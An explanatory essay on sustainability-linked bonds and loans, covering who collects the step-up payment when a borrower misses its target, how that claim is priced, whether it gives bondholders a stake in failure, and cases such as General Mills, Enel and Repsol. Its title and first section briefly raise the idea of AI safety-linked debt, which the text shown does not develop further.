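# Who Should Be Paid When a Sustainability Target Is Missed, and What It Means for AI Safety-Linked Debt

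## What sustainability-linked debt is and who is paid when a target is missed

Sustainability-linked debt is borrowing whose interest cost depends on whether the borrower meets a stated environmental or social target. For example, a company might promise to cut its emissions by a fifth within five years and agree to pay a slightly higher interest rate if it fails. Under most of these contracts, the extra interest goes to the investors who lent the money, so they gain when the company fails, even though they often lent because they wanted it to succeed. Lawyers have objected to this, some investors have pledged to give such gains away, and a minority of borrowers have agreed to pay charities or buy carbon offsets instead. AI safety-linked debt would be borrowing by an AI developer whose cost depends on whether it keeps stated safety commitments, and anyone designing it would also have to choose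 who receives the extra payment.

### Bonds, loans and basis points

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The borrower is the issuer, and whoever owns a piece is its holder. Each piece has a face value, often $1,000, which the issuer repays on the maturity date. Until then the issuer pays interest, called the coupon, usually once or twice a year. The bond's market price changes from day to day, but the contract sets the coupon in advance. A holder who sells passes all later coupons to the buyer, so an investor who bought last week collects the same interest as one who has held the bond since it was issued.

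Interest rates on bonds often differ by very small amounts, and investors measure these differences in basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 25 basis points on a $1,000 bond come to $2.50 a year.

A sustainability-linked bond (SLB) is an ordinary bond with an added condition. The issuer chooses something to measure, promises to reach a target level, and names a test date. If it misses the target, the interest rate usually rises (a step-up). A few contracts instead lower the rate if the issuer succeeds (a step-down). The issuer may spend the money on anything, whereas issuers of green bonds, which are older and much more common, must spend it on environmental projects. The interest on a green bond does not depend on how the company performs afterwards.

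A sustainability-linked loan (SLL) is the same arrangement with banks as the lenders. Banks commonly charge companies a benchmark interest rate plus a margin. In an SLL, the margin moves by a few basis points depending on the borrower's sustainability results. In April 2021, General Mills (2021), the American food company, announced that it had renewed a $2.7 billion credit line on these terms, with pricing that depended partly on the greenhouse gas emissions of its own operations. The banks receive any extra margin.

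### One bond from issue to test date

General Mills followed the loan with a bond six months later. General Mills (2021) reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that on 5 October it had agreed to sell $500 million of notes to a group of banks including BNP Paribas and J.P. Morgan. The sale was to close on 14 October. The notes carry an annual coupon of 2.25%, paid in two instalments, so the holders together receive $5.625 million every six months. They get their $500 million back in October 2031.

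*Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) uses this bond as its typical case. The target was to cut the company's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions by 21% from their 2020 level by 25 May 2025. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sites and vehicles, and scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. If the company missed the target, the coupon would rise by 25 basis points, to 2.5%, from 14 April 2026 until maturity.

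The penalty would have been a quarter of one percent of $500 million, or $1.25 million a year. General Mills stated when it issued the bond that a miss would increase the interest it owed to bond investors. A pension fund with $10 million of the notes would have received an extra $25,000 a year. None of the money would have gone towards the emissions the company had failed to cut.

The sum is tiny for a company of this size. Feldhütter and colleagues add the maximum penalty on a General Mills SLL, which they put at 10 basis points on $1 billion, and calculate a total of $2.25 million a year if the company missed both targets. That would have raised its 2021 interest bill of $430.9 million by about half of one percent.

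Before the sale, General Mills obtained an outside opinion on the target, as is customary. ISS Corporate (2021) judged the target consistent with the reductions needed to hold global warming to 1.5°C and backed by a credible plan. The emissions record in that opinion, which Feldhütter and colleagues reproduce, makes the target look a little less demanding. The company emitted 0.88 million tonnes in 2018, 0.71 million in 2019 and 0.75 million in 2020, and its target for 2025 was 0.59 million. That is a cut of about 21% from 2020, but about 17% from 2019.

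The company beat the target easily. General Mills' *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026) puts scope 1 and 2 emissions in fiscal 2025 at 0.36 million tonnes, 55% below a 2020 baseline that the company has since restated as 0.8 million. Emissions were 0.34 million tonnes the year before. On those figures, the holders had no claim to a higher coupon in April 2026.

The figures are "market-based", so they take account of contracts for renewable power and renewable energy certificates as well as physical changes at the company's plants. The bond's target also covered only scope 1 and 2 emissions, which made up about 6% of the 12.7 million tonnes that General Mills attributes to its whole value chain in 2020. Most of the rest comes from suppliers, mainly from farming and ingredients. Emissions across the whole value chain had fallen by 14%.

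### When issuers do miss

Other issuers have had to pay. The Italian energy company Enel missed an emissions target, which triggered a step-up of 25 basis points on ten bonds on 23 April 2024. Feldhütter and colleagues put the additional interest at €25 million, or 0.44% of Enel's interest expenses. Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor have since disclosed misses that also triggered payments to investors, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*. Air France-KLM blamed late deliveries of new aircraft and longer flight times caused by geopolitical circumstances. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, analysed 17 SLBs in 2024 and found that four had missed their targets.

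The payment to holders is the usual design, though there are several ways of making it. Feldhütter and colleagues sorted the bonds issued between 2018 and March 2024 by type of penalty:

| Consequence written into the bond | Bonds | Amount ($ billion) | Who is better off after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon step-up | 427 | 198.3 | Holders |
| One-off cash payment, or a higher repayment when the bond is redeemed | 86 | 29.1 | Holders |
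| Coupon can step up or down | 68 | 16.9 | Holders |
| Carbon offsets or a donation | 62 | 11.3 | Offset sellers or charities |
| Complex | 33 | 7.7 | Unclear |
| Coupon step-down only | 8 | 0.5 | Holders, who keep the higher coupon |
| No information | 36 | 7.9 | Unknown |

The categories add up to 720 bonds, though the paper gives a total of 722, and the whole set was worth $273 billion. Bondholders gain from a miss in 589 of them, about 82% by number and 90% by value. The bonds that pay for offsets or donations make up 9% by number but only 4% by value, so they are smaller than average. Of the 427 pure step-up bonds, 220 have a step-up of exactly 25 basis points, which suggests that issuers copy a market convention more than they work out what sum would change their own behaviour.

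Paying outsiders was even rarer in the market's first years. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2023) examined bonds issued up to the end of 2021. Of the 203 with a single type of penalty, three provided for donations and three for the purchase of carbon credits. The two studies used different databases and classified bonds differently, so the rise from 3% to 9% is only approximate, but the share probably did increase.

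Bondholders may collect little after a missed target, even if the contract includes a step-up. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that the test dates of step-up bonds fell, on average, 57% of the way through the bond's life, which leaves fewer coupons to increase. Many issuers also keep the right to repay early, or "call" the bond, and 83% of the callable bonds in the sample had a first call date within six months of the test date. An issuer that expects to miss can then repay the debt and avoid most of the step-up. Some contracts charge for this, but the average charge was a one-time 15.4 basis points, compared with an average step-up of 31.2 basis points every year.

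### The market and the European review

SLBs are now a small and shrinking part of the bond market. Annual issuance peaked at $96 billion in 2021, according to Sustainable Investor. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* reports $14 billion for 2025, about 1% of the green, social and sustainability debt it counts, although it includes only deals that meet the organisation's own criteria. Moody's, the credit rating agency, forecast $25 billion of SLBs for 2026, compared with $530 billion of green bonds. SLB volumes fell again in the first half of 2026, according to ESG Today's *Green Bond Issuance Hits New Record in Q2 2026*.

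The EU's 2023 green bond regulation requires the European Commission to report by 21 December 2026 on whether SLBs need their own rules, and to propose legislation where appropriate. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have published the report. In *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, a briefing written ahead of the report, Folker de Witte (2026) finds it difficult to justify extending the EU's green bond label to SLBs under present conditions. De Witte accepts that investors lack information the market seems unlikely to supply on its own, since an issuer with a demanding target has no accepted way to distinguish itself from one with an easy target. But the fixed cost of a label would fall hardest on small issuers, and companies that can make their commitments in private might move to the loan market. De Witte also raises doubts about the bonds' small step-ups,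 early repayment and weak or partial targets, but not about who receives the penalty.

### The objection to paying holders

That omission is a little surprising, because the objection to paying holders is simple and, for this market, old. An investor who buys an SLB hoping that emissions will fall earns more if they do not. The penalty is meant to pressure the issuer, but it gives the issuer's lenders, who are among the people best placed to apply pressure, a financial reason to be content with a missed target. Holders also have no obligation to spend any of the money on the problem.

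*Enhanced terms can increase appetite for sustainability-linked bonds* (2022), by the law firm A&O Shearman (then Allen & Overy), observes that "investors actually benefit from a company's bad environmental performance". The firm still considered sustainability-linked bonds more effective than conventional green and social bonds. It reported that some investors had pledged to donate any gains from missed targets to charity, and it proposed writing donations or offset payments into the bonds as the default, so that the outcome would not depend on each investor's conscience.

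Some investors view the payments more favorably. Michaël Soued, a portfolio manager at Ostrum Asset Management, told Sustainable Investor that the recent misses were a sign of a maturing market and created opportunities for investors who want both a return and a way to hold companies to account. Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute argued that a miss has to be plausible for the product to work. Richardson has a point, because an issuer that could never miss its target would pay nobody and would have to do very little to meet it. But this argument supports hard targets and penalties that issuers actually pay, and it would apply equally if the money went to a charity instead of investors.

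The lawyers are right that holders gain when a company misses its target. Whether that gain does harm depends on how large it is compared with everything else they could gain or lose from the same company, and on whether they can make a miss more likely.

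## What a missed target is worth to a bondholder

An investor who owns a sustainability-linked bond (SLB) with a step-up in effect owns an ordinary bond from the same company, with the same maturity and starting coupon, plus a claim that pays small sums after the test date only if the company has missed its target. Feldhütter and colleagues price SLBs this way. Leaving aside anything else a miss might reveal about the company, the ordinary bond is worth the same whether or not the company meets its target, so only the claim gives the holder a financial interest in a miss.

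### Pricing the claim

In simplified form, the value of the claim is

O = p × (S₁D₁ + S₂D₂ + … + SₙDₙ)

O is what the claim is worth today. S₁ to Sₙ are the extra payments the issuer would owe after a miss, and p is the probability of a miss. D₁ to Dₙ are the discount factors for those payments. Each is today's value of one dollar due from this issuer on the payment date. It is close to 1 for a payment due next month from a solid company, and much lower for a payment due in ten years from a financially weak one. If all the payments fell due on a single day, O would be the total penalty times the probability of a miss times one discount factor. The price of the SLB is the price of the ordinary bond plus O.

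In the model of Feldhütter and colleagues, the discount factor for a payment t years away is e^(−(r+λ)t), where r is the risk-free interest rate and λ is the rate at which companies like the issuer default. The formula includes λ because a bankrupt issuer pays no penalties. The full model also allows for investors who pay a little extra for the sustainability label itself.

The short formula assumes that the chance of a miss is independent of interest rates and the issuer's solvency, which is not always true. A company in financial trouble may cut its environmental spending, miss its target and then default, in which case the claim is worth less than the formula suggests. The p implied by a market price can also differ from the real odds, because investors pay more for money that arrives in bad times than in good times. They may therefore pay a price consistent with a 30% chance of a miss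 even if none of them believes the chance is 30%.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, the claim should be worth at least zero and at most the discounted sum of the penalties.

### The General Mills bond in numbers

The General Mills step-up of 25 basis points adds $0.125 every half-year per $100 of face value. The first higher payment would have come in October 2026 and the last in October 2031, for a total of $1.375 over eleven payments.

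Suppose investors discount the bond at 4% a year, or 2% per half-year. In April 2026, the first of the eleven payments is worth about 12.3 cents and the last about 10.1 cents. All eleven together are worth $1.22. At the same rate, the ordinary part of the bond is worth $91.44, which is below face value because its 2.25% coupon is lower than the 4% discount rate.

Suppose the result is about to come out and investors put the chance of a miss at 30%. The claim is worth 30% of $1.22, or about $0.37, and the SLB trades at $91.80. If the company announces a miss, the payments become certain and the price rises by about $0.86, to $92.66. If it met the target, the claim is worthless and the price falls by about $0.37, to $91.44. A pension fund with $10 million of the notes would gain roughly $86,000 from a miss and lose roughly $37,000 if the target is met.

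The 30% is an illustration, but it is close to what a simple forecast would have given when General Mills issued the bond. To estimate the chance of a miss, Feldhütter and colleagues assume that a company's emissions keep changing at their past average pace, with random variation as large as before. General Mills had published three years of figures, in which emissions fell by an average of 0.065 million tonnes a year. At that pace, emissions would have reached about 0.43 million tonnes in 2025, well below the target of 0.59 million. But they had dropped sharply in one year and risen in the next, and with that much variation the method gives about a 31% chance of a miss. Two annual changes are very little data, so Feldhütter and colleagues pull their estimates for individual companies strongly towards the average. General Mills did better than its trend, and the claim expired worthless.

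Across all the bonds with penalties payable to holders, the paper puts the average chance of a miss at 39% if companies carry on as before and 14% if they improve twice as fast. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute found four misses among 17 bonds, or 24%, which is between the two estimates.

### Expecting no profit and still gaining from a miss

Critics who say that bondholders profit from failure may mean either of two things, and only one of them is always true.

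They are wrong if they mean that investors who buy SLBs at a fair price make money, on average, from companies that miss their targets. The buyer in the example has a 30% chance of gaining $0.86 and a 70% chance of losing $0.37, which roughly cancel out. The buyer paid the issuer for the chance of a step-up at the outset, through a higher price or a lower starting coupon.

Or they may mean that an investor who already owns the bond is better off if the company misses its target. This is true whatever the investor paid for the bond, because that money is already spent. The General Mills holder is $1.22 better off per $100 after a miss than after a success, regardless of what the market expected. If the market had put the chance of a miss at 10%, the holder would have gained about $1.10 from a miss and lost about $0.12 from a success. At 90%, the holder would have gained about $0.12 from a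 miss and lost about $1.10 from a success.

So evidence that the market prices SLBs fairly would answer the complaint about undeserved profits, but it would not touch the complaint about incentives.

The gain also arrives before the higher coupons do, and it goes to whoever owns the bond when the odds change. Someone who buys at $92.66 after the announcement will collect all eleven higher coupons, but has already paid for them in the price and earns only the going rate of 4%. The seller keeps the gain without ever receiving a higher coupon. This complicates the pledges some investors have made to give their gains to charity. A pledge that covered only the extra coupons would miss any gain made by selling, and an investor who bought after the announcement under the same pledge would be giving away money that was never a gain.

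### Step-downs leave the holder's stake unchanged

One apparent solution is a step-down, which rewards success instead of penalising failure, so no holder's coupon would rise because of a miss.

The holder's position would be the same. Take the General Mills bond again, but let the coupon fall from 2.25% to 2% after a success and stay where it is after a miss. With the same discount rate and the same 30% chance of a miss, the prices per $100 of face value are:

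| Design | Before the result | After a miss | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up: 2.25%, rising to 2.5% after a miss | 91.80 | 92.66 | 91.44 |
| Step-down: 2.25%, falling to 2% after a success | 90.58 | 91.44 | 90.21 |

In both designs, the holder gains $0.86 from a miss and loses $0.37 from a success, give or take a cent of rounding. The step-down bond costs $1.22 less in every column because it pays the investor less.

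*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) uses a single-period bond with face value F, penalty G and interest rate R. If p is again the chance of a miss, the step-up bond is worth (F + pG)/(1 + R). If the issuer instead owes G less when it meets the target, the bond is worth (F − (1 − p)G)/(1 + R). The difference is G/(1 + R), which does not depend on p, so the choice of design does not change which result anyone prefers. Berrada and colleagues conclude that the issuer has the same incentive to meet the target under both designs. The same reasoning applies to the investor.

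Some investors may nevertheless see a difference. NatWest's *Step-downs*, written after the seafood company Thai Union issued one of the first SLBs with a step-down, describes impact investors who are uncomfortable with being seen to "profit" from a company's failure. The bank thought they might be early supporters of step-downs. A step-down solves their problem if they are worried about how a higher coupon would look to their own clients, but not if they dislike having a financial stake in the company's failure.

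NatWest gives other reasons for step-downs that do not depend on appearances. The chance of a lower coupon might persuade a borrower to accept a harder target. Margins on bank credit lines usually move in both directions, so a company could use similar terms for its loans and bonds. The bank also reported that the main worry about step-downs is that a company with an easy target would get a discount for doing nothing. Few issuers have adopted them.

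### Do holders overpay?

The amount a bondholder gains from a missed target does not depend on what they paid for the bond, but the issuer's profit does. If investors overpay, the issuer can profit from issuing the bond even if it misses the target and pays every penalty, although the step-up would still reduce that profit.

*Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) matched each of 102 SLBs with an ordinary bond from the same issuer, in the same currency and with the same seniority, choosing the closest available issue date, maturity and size. It compared their yields at issue. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at a given price, so a lower yield means cheaper borrowing for the issuer. In the paper's first version, from January 2022, the SLBs yielded 29.2 basis points less on average, while the average step-up was 26.6 basis points and applied only to the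 later years. The estimated savings were on average more than 60% larger than the maximum penalty. Kölbel and Lambillon called this a "free lunch" for some issuers, although about a third of the companies saved nothing.

By December 2022, Kölbel and Lambillon had lowered their estimate of the average saving from 29.2 to 9 basis points and found that the saving had shrunk over time. They still concluded that savings exceeded the maximum penalty on average. On a ten-year bond like General Mills', a saving of 29.2 basis points a year comes to $2.92 per $100, more than twice the maximum penalty of $1.375. A saving of 9 basis points a year comes to only $0.90, so the company would have lost money overall if it had missed its target and paid that penalty.

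The yields of SLBs leave out any step-up, so part of the apparent discount is what investors paid for the right to receive it. Berrada and colleagues warn that this can make a sustainability premium appear where none exists. Their warning holds for the claim that investors pay for sustainability, but the "free lunch" claim is stronger because it compares the saving with the largest penalty the issuer could owe.

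The other problem, which seems to me more serious, is timing. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that the average issue date was March 2020 for the ordinary bonds, when Covid had shaken the markets, and September 2021 for the matched SLBs, when conditions were much calmer. Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for changes in risk-free rates in part of their analysis, but the extra return that investors demand for lending to companies had changed too.

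Berrada and colleagues instead calculated what each bond would be worth if the company were certain to meet its target and what it would be worth if the company were certain to miss it. They then placed the issue price on a scale where 0 is the first value and 1 is the second. A fair price should normally fall between the two, although investors who value the environmental benefit could reasonably pay a price above 1. In the October 2024 version of the paper, which covers 146 bonds issued up to February 2022, 53% were priced below 0, which is too cheap, and 36% were priced above 1, which is too expensive. Only about one in ten fell inside the range.

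Results that extreme suggest a measurement problem. The paper values the bonds using average yields for companies in the same industry with the same credit rating, and individual companies can differ a good deal from the average. The scale is also very sensitive. For the General Mills bond at issuance, an error of about 13 basis points in the assumed yield is enough to move the result from 0 to 1. Still, bonds that scored higher did worse over the next 20 trading days, by about 0.56 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Errors in the industry averages would not obviously produce that pattern, so some buyers probably did overpay at issuance and lose the difference within weeks.

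The closest comparison comes from Feldhütter and colleagues, who studied the trading prices of 75 SLBs from April 2020 to March 2024. For each of 24,349 daily comparisons, they used two ordinary bonds from the same company, usually one with a shorter maturity and one with a longer maturity, to estimate the yield of an ordinary bond with the SLB's maturity. SLBs with penalties payable to holders cost $0.58 more per $100 of face value than equivalent ordinary bonds, and the penalties averaged about $1.04 in total. Investors therefore paid less extra for these SLBs than the maximum they could receive in penalties, and the researchers found no evidence of mispricing.

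This is good evidence against a general free lunch, but "no mispricing" here means only that the premium lay between zero and the full penalty. The premium of $0.58 is more than half the penalty, although the paper puts the chance of a miss at 14% to 39%. Only about $0.06 of it was for the sustainability label, in line with the small premium the paper finds on bonds that pay charities or buy offsets. By the paper's estimates, investors paid between $0.22 and $0.42 more for the claim to the penalty than its expected return, though the lower figure could be due to chance. The paper interprets the difference as the price of a hedge, but it could equally be modest overpayment.

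Even that difference may not be real, because SLBs are newer than the ordinary bonds in the comparison and trade more often, and investors pay more for bonds that are easy to sell. Adjusting for this reduces the premium to roughly zero. Taken literally, that estimate would mean buyers got the claim for nothing, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fair price.

Lefournier (2023) reached a compatible conclusion by argument in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*. An SLB and an ordinary bond from the same borrower carry the same credit risk, so they should offer the same yield once the bondholder's claim to a possible step-up is counted. An issuer therefore cannot make its borrowing much cheaper by adjusting the size, timing or likelihood of the step-up.

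It is less clear whether investors respond to the size of the penalty. The formula implies that a 50-point step-up is worth twice as much as a 25-point one, and Feldhütter and colleagues found that an extra dollar of potential penalties raised the premium by a little over a dollar. But *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, 2026), which used a much larger sample of 561 bonds at issue, found that investors accepted a lower yield on bonds with a step-up clause, while the size of the step-up made no consistent difference.

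The disagreement may come from the methods. Long and colleagues compared bonds from different companies, with yields that ranged from almost nothing to more than 16 percentage points above the risk-free rate. A difference of 10 or 20 basis points in the step-up is hard to detect amid that much variation, most of which disappears when the bonds compared come from the same company. Another possible explanation is that many investors who buy at issue check only whether a bond has a penalty and never work out what the penalty is worth.

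Some buyers probably overpaid in the market's early years, when demand was strong, but later prices are roughly consistent with fair value. I would not conclude from these studies that holders systematically overpay.

### Trading on expected misses

If prices are only roughly right, an investor who is good at predicting misses can make money. In the General Mills example, someone who was sure of a miss while the market still put the chance at 30% could have bought at $91.80 and sold at $92.66 after the announcement, a return of just under 1% before trading costs.

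In an article from around January 2025, Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute explained to IPE (2025), a publication for pension investors, how such opportunities arise. Until the issuer reports its result, investors can only speculate about whether the higher coupon will apply. When the issuer confirms a miss, the probability of the higher coupon jumps to 100%, and the price should jump too. But many bond investors rely on data from Bloomberg, which takes time to update its records. The update often alerts people who missed the announcement and moves the price again.

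In the formula, p becomes 1 on the day of the announcement, and nothing about the claim changes when a database later records the miss. If the price moves again at that point, some investors were trading on old information. Richardson called these "inefficiencies in the pricing" and said they might offer opportunities to investors who found them. The institute had also produced evidence that some SLBs were underpriced. Long and colleagues' results fit this account reasonably well, since they found only limited and inconsistent price reactions when issuers reported poor progress towards their targets.

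Axpo, Switzerland's largest power producer, prompted the article by falling 34% short of its renewable energy goals. IPE cited estimates that the step-up would cost the company about CHF 3.84 million. Richardson expected many misses in 2025 because many companies had chosen that year as their deadline.

Larger institutions have since taken an interest. In July 2026 the British bank Barclays saw opportunities to earn returns on sustainability-linked debt when companies miss their targets, according to García Villarejo (2026), *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos* ("Sustainable bonds now reward those who anticipate misses").

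Trading of this kind has a public benefit because it turns the bond's price into a forecast. If the General Mills bond had traded at $92.20 just before the result, that price would have implied about a 62% chance of a miss. The trading also changes who owns the bonds. Investors who bought an SLB to support a company's climate plan also acquired a financial stake in its failure, which they may well regret. Investors who bought because a miss looked likely have the same $1.22 at stake but no reason to hope that the company succeeds.

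## Whether bondholders would act on a preference for failure

A financial stake in a missed target does harm only if someone acts on it. The criticism of paying bondholders therefore depends on three claims: they are better off after a miss, they can make one more likely, and they do so.

People in the market take the criticism seriously. According to Capital Monitor, a sustainable finance publication, the ratings business Sustainable Fitch has warned of moral hazard. Feldhütter and colleagues report that issuers who choose bonds that pay for donations or offsets often cite moral hazard too, along with an accounting problem for investors, who may have to treat a bond with a target-linked coupon as a derivative and revalue it regularly.

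### The hedging defence

The General Mills holder's gain of $1.22 per $100 holds only if a miss changes nothing else about the bond. Defenders of step-ups argue that a company that falls behind on its sustainability plans may lose investors or face tougher regulation, and that lenders may then want a higher return. In that case the price of its bonds falls, and the extra coupon only makes up the loss. "It's just a hedge that SLBs offer to investors," Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute told IPE.

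The defence works if the price falls far enough. A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to its yield. With a duration of five, the price falls by about 0.05% for each basis point the yield rises. In April 2026 the General Mills bond had a duration of just over five and, with the step-up, a price of $92.66, so each basis point would cost the holder about 4.7 cents. Dividing $1.22 by 4.7 cents gives a break-even of about 26 basis points. If a miss raised the yield investors demand from General Mills by less than that, the holder would still be better off than after a success.

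When a step-up lasts for the rest of a bond's life, the break-even rise in yield is almost the same as the step-up, so adding 25 basis points to the coupon roughly cancels out a 25 basis point rise in the yield. A quick test for any bond of this type is whether a miss would raise the company's borrowing costs by as much as the penalty.

An investor's interest in a miss also depends on what else it owns. Suppose a pension fund holds $10 million of the General Mills SLB and $30 million of the company's ordinary bonds, with a similar price and duration. A miss is worth $122,000 to the fund through the step-up. But each basis point of extra yield costs it about $4,700 on the SLB and $14,000 on the other bonds, so a rise of six or seven basis points would cancel the gain. Large bond funds often hold several bonds from the same company, so their interest in a miss is weaker than it would be if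 they held only the SLB.

### What happened to Enel's bonds

Enel's miss in April 2024 is a direct test because the step-up applied to ten of its SLBs but not to the rest of its debt. If the miss had damaged Enel's credit, the unaffected bonds should have fallen. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* (2024) reports that they "hardly budged". The affected bonds rose, and beat the unaffected ones by 0.59% on average, according to IPE.

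Other observers measured the same movement in yields. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* reports that the affected bonds' spreads (their yields above a benchmark) fell by 5 to 10 basis points on the first day. MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB)* (2024) reports that the bonds outperformed by 10 to 20 basis points through the following morning. Both say investors had expected the step-up but had not fully priced it in.

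TwentyFour estimated the additional interest at about €83 million over the bonds' remaining lives. That is 0.8% of the €10.2 billion affected, so a gain of 0.59% was most of the step-up's value. Enel's bondholders were compensated for a loss they do not seem to have suffered.

This was a mild miss by a large company. Enel emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour against a target of 148, though its figure had fallen by 30% in a year. A miss caused by serious financial trouble would probably have hurt its other bonds. Even so, GlobalCapital doubts that bond investors fear missed sustainability targets, since few pay attention when a company without SLBs misses one.

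A miss can even accompany good news for lenders. An airline or cement company that sells more than expected may also emit more, so the step-up arrives when the company can most easily repay its debts. Feldhütter and colleagues discuss this possibility for the economy as a whole. If emissions rise in booms, SLBs with emissions targets pay out in good times and are poor hedges, but if high emissions lead to climate disasters that damage the economy, the bonds pay out when investors most need the money.

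Their evidence for hedging is weakest for emissions, the most common type of target. For bonds with other targets, investors paid more for the possible penalties than the payments were worth on average, by $0.63 to $0.86 per $100, and two of the three estimates are statistically significant. For bonds with only emissions targets, the estimates range from $0.15 more to $0.03 less, and none is statistically significant. The test also concerns a different kind of hedge from Richardson's. It examines whether investors value the payments as protection against wider risks, not whether a particular issuer's bonds lose value after a miss.

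So the hedging defence may apply to some issuers, particularly weak ones, but the available evidence suggests that holders of a typical SLB gain from a miss.

### Coupons that rise when a credit rating falls

Step-ups are more plausibly hedges when they depend on the borrower's credit rating. GlobalCapital describes bonds from European companies rated BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Their coupons rose by 125 basis points if the company lost that rating. Investors knew that a downgrade was a real risk and would reduce the value of their bonds, so they accepted a lower yield in return for the protection.

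Economists call this performance-sensitive debt. Raising the interest rate as a company weakens compensates lenders for the greater risk of default, but it also increases that risk. *Performance-Sensitive Debt* (Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi, 2010) models a company whose shareholders keep paying interest only while their hope of a recovery is worth the cost. The rising rate makes waiting for a recovery more expensive just when the prospects are worst. The shareholders therefore give up sooner than they would with fixed-rate debt of the same market value, so the company defaults earlier and its shares are worth less.

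Companies still use such debt because, the paper argues, it lets strong borrowers distinguish themselves. A company that expects to improve can accept the terms at little expected cost. In the data, borrowers that chose performance-sensitive loans were more likely than those that chose fixed-rate loans to have their credit ratings rise later.

An ordinary SLB penalty is too small to push a company into default, but a step-up large enough to change corporate behaviour could do so if the companies most likely to miss were also short of cash. Bruno Caron, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Miller Thomson, has warned that a high enough penalty could also attract investors who buy a bond because they expect a miss. Lefournier argues that a significant step-up suits neither the issuer nor the investors.

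### How holders could make a miss more likely

Bondholders do not run the company, and GlobalCapital argues that the market greatly overestimates its influence. Companies decide whether to replace polluting equipment based on technology, competition and regulation, and the sums involved are much larger than a coupon step-up. This argument gives reason to doubt both that SLBs will speed up decarbonisation and that their holders will slow it down.

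Another obstacle is the small amount of money at stake. If every holder of the $500 million General Mills bond had cooperated to cause a miss, together they would have gained about $6.1 million. A fund with a quarter of the issue would have gained about $1.5 million, before paying for lawyers or lobbying.

Holders still have some formal power, because an issuer may need their permission to change a bond's terms. The process is slow. For bonds governed by German law, Clifford Chance's *Developments in bondholder consent solicitations for German law governed bonds* (2025) describes preparations that involve a notary, an agent to count the votes, lawyers and possibly an investment bank.

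Suppose General Mills had asked its bondholders to relax the target when the chance of a miss was 30%. By agreeing, they would have given up a claim worth $0.37 per $100, or about $1.8 million across the whole issue. Self-interested holders would have refused to do this without compensation. Their refusal would have kept the original target in force, so in this case their interest in the penalty would have helped the climate.

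Holders might agree to drop the target for a price, though. Suppose instead that the company could still meet the target by spending $4 million, and would otherwise owe penalties worth $6.1 million. Without a deal, it would spend the $4 million and the holders would receive nothing. If it paid the holders $2 million to drop the target, it would save $2 million and they would gain $2 million, but the emissions cut would be lost. Bond issuers commonly pay holders a fee for agreeing to changes, so the deal would look ordinary. This is probably the most realistic way for holders to profit by making failure more likely.

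Some investors have, understandably, asked for such payments. Lewis and Walsh (2022), in *SLB market considers KPI flex*, reported on the debate over changing targets when the war in Ukraine was making some harder to meet. Ulf Erlandsson, the chief executive of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, wanted issuers to pay fair value for changing a target. That would protect investors from losing a valuable claim, but issuers could still weaken the target. Barbara Calvi of Morgan Stanley Investment Management preferred that issuers seek consent for material changes, and wanted to see how the company would have performed against the original target. Rhys Petheram of Jupiter Asset Management accepted resets if issuers also made targets harder when, for example, they sold a heavily polluting business.

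The law firm Latham & Watkins had seen no requests for SLB holders' consent to new targets by May 2023 (*Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets*, 2023). There appears to be no published count of how holders have voted on such requests since then.

Many issuers do not need a bondholder vote to change their targets. Lewis and Walsh note that Enel and the French industrial company Legrand can do so on their own after major acquisitions or disposals. Reorg (2023), a credit research firm, found that European SLBs issued in the first half of 2023 still allowed issuers to adjust for events such as acquisitions and new regulations without expressly requiring consent. Loans are more flexible because a borrower can talk to a small group of banks. Lewis and Walsh quote a NatWest banker as saying that requests to adjust loan targets are not unusual.

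### Disputes over whether the issuer missed

Holders can also argue about how the issuer measures its performance. In 2021 the Spanish energy company Repsol issued €650 million of notes due in 2029 and promised to cut its carbon intensity (emissions per unit of energy supplied) by 12% between 2016 and 2025. It later changed which jointly owned businesses it counted, and in what proportion. Repsol's *Carbon Intensity Indicator and Carbon Intensity Indicator Percentage for SLBs* gives the reduction as 16.3% under the new method and 11.0% under the old one.

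The choice of method therefore decided whether the company had met its target. Repsol maintains that the new method is consistent with the bond's terms, but it chose to pay the step-up "in recognition of investor expectations". The coupon rose by 25 basis points from July 2026, which adds €1.625 million a year. Repsol also intends to pay the step-up on a second bond if the old method shows a miss in 2030.

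Litvinskis (2026), in *The merits and mechanics of sustainability-linked bonds*, concludes that even disputed targets can bring bondholders more income. The dispute did not change what Repsol emitted. Bondholders had a financial reason to prefer the stricter calculation, and in this case their interest supported the company's original promise. Repsol does not say which investors expected the payment or whether any had pressed for it.

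The incentive could also be less useful, because some bondholders can gain from an administrative failure even if the company's emissions are on target. The law firm CMS found that more than half of the SLBs it studied also apply the step-up if the issuer fails to publish its report or if the outside reviewer qualifies its opinion.

The date a company publishes its sustainability statement can also affect when bondholders first receive a higher coupon, as it did for the Italian utility A2A. After A2A missed a target, the increase was to start with the first interest period after publication. Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up* (2025) notes that the auditor signed the statement on 31 March 2025, about two weeks after the annual coupon date.

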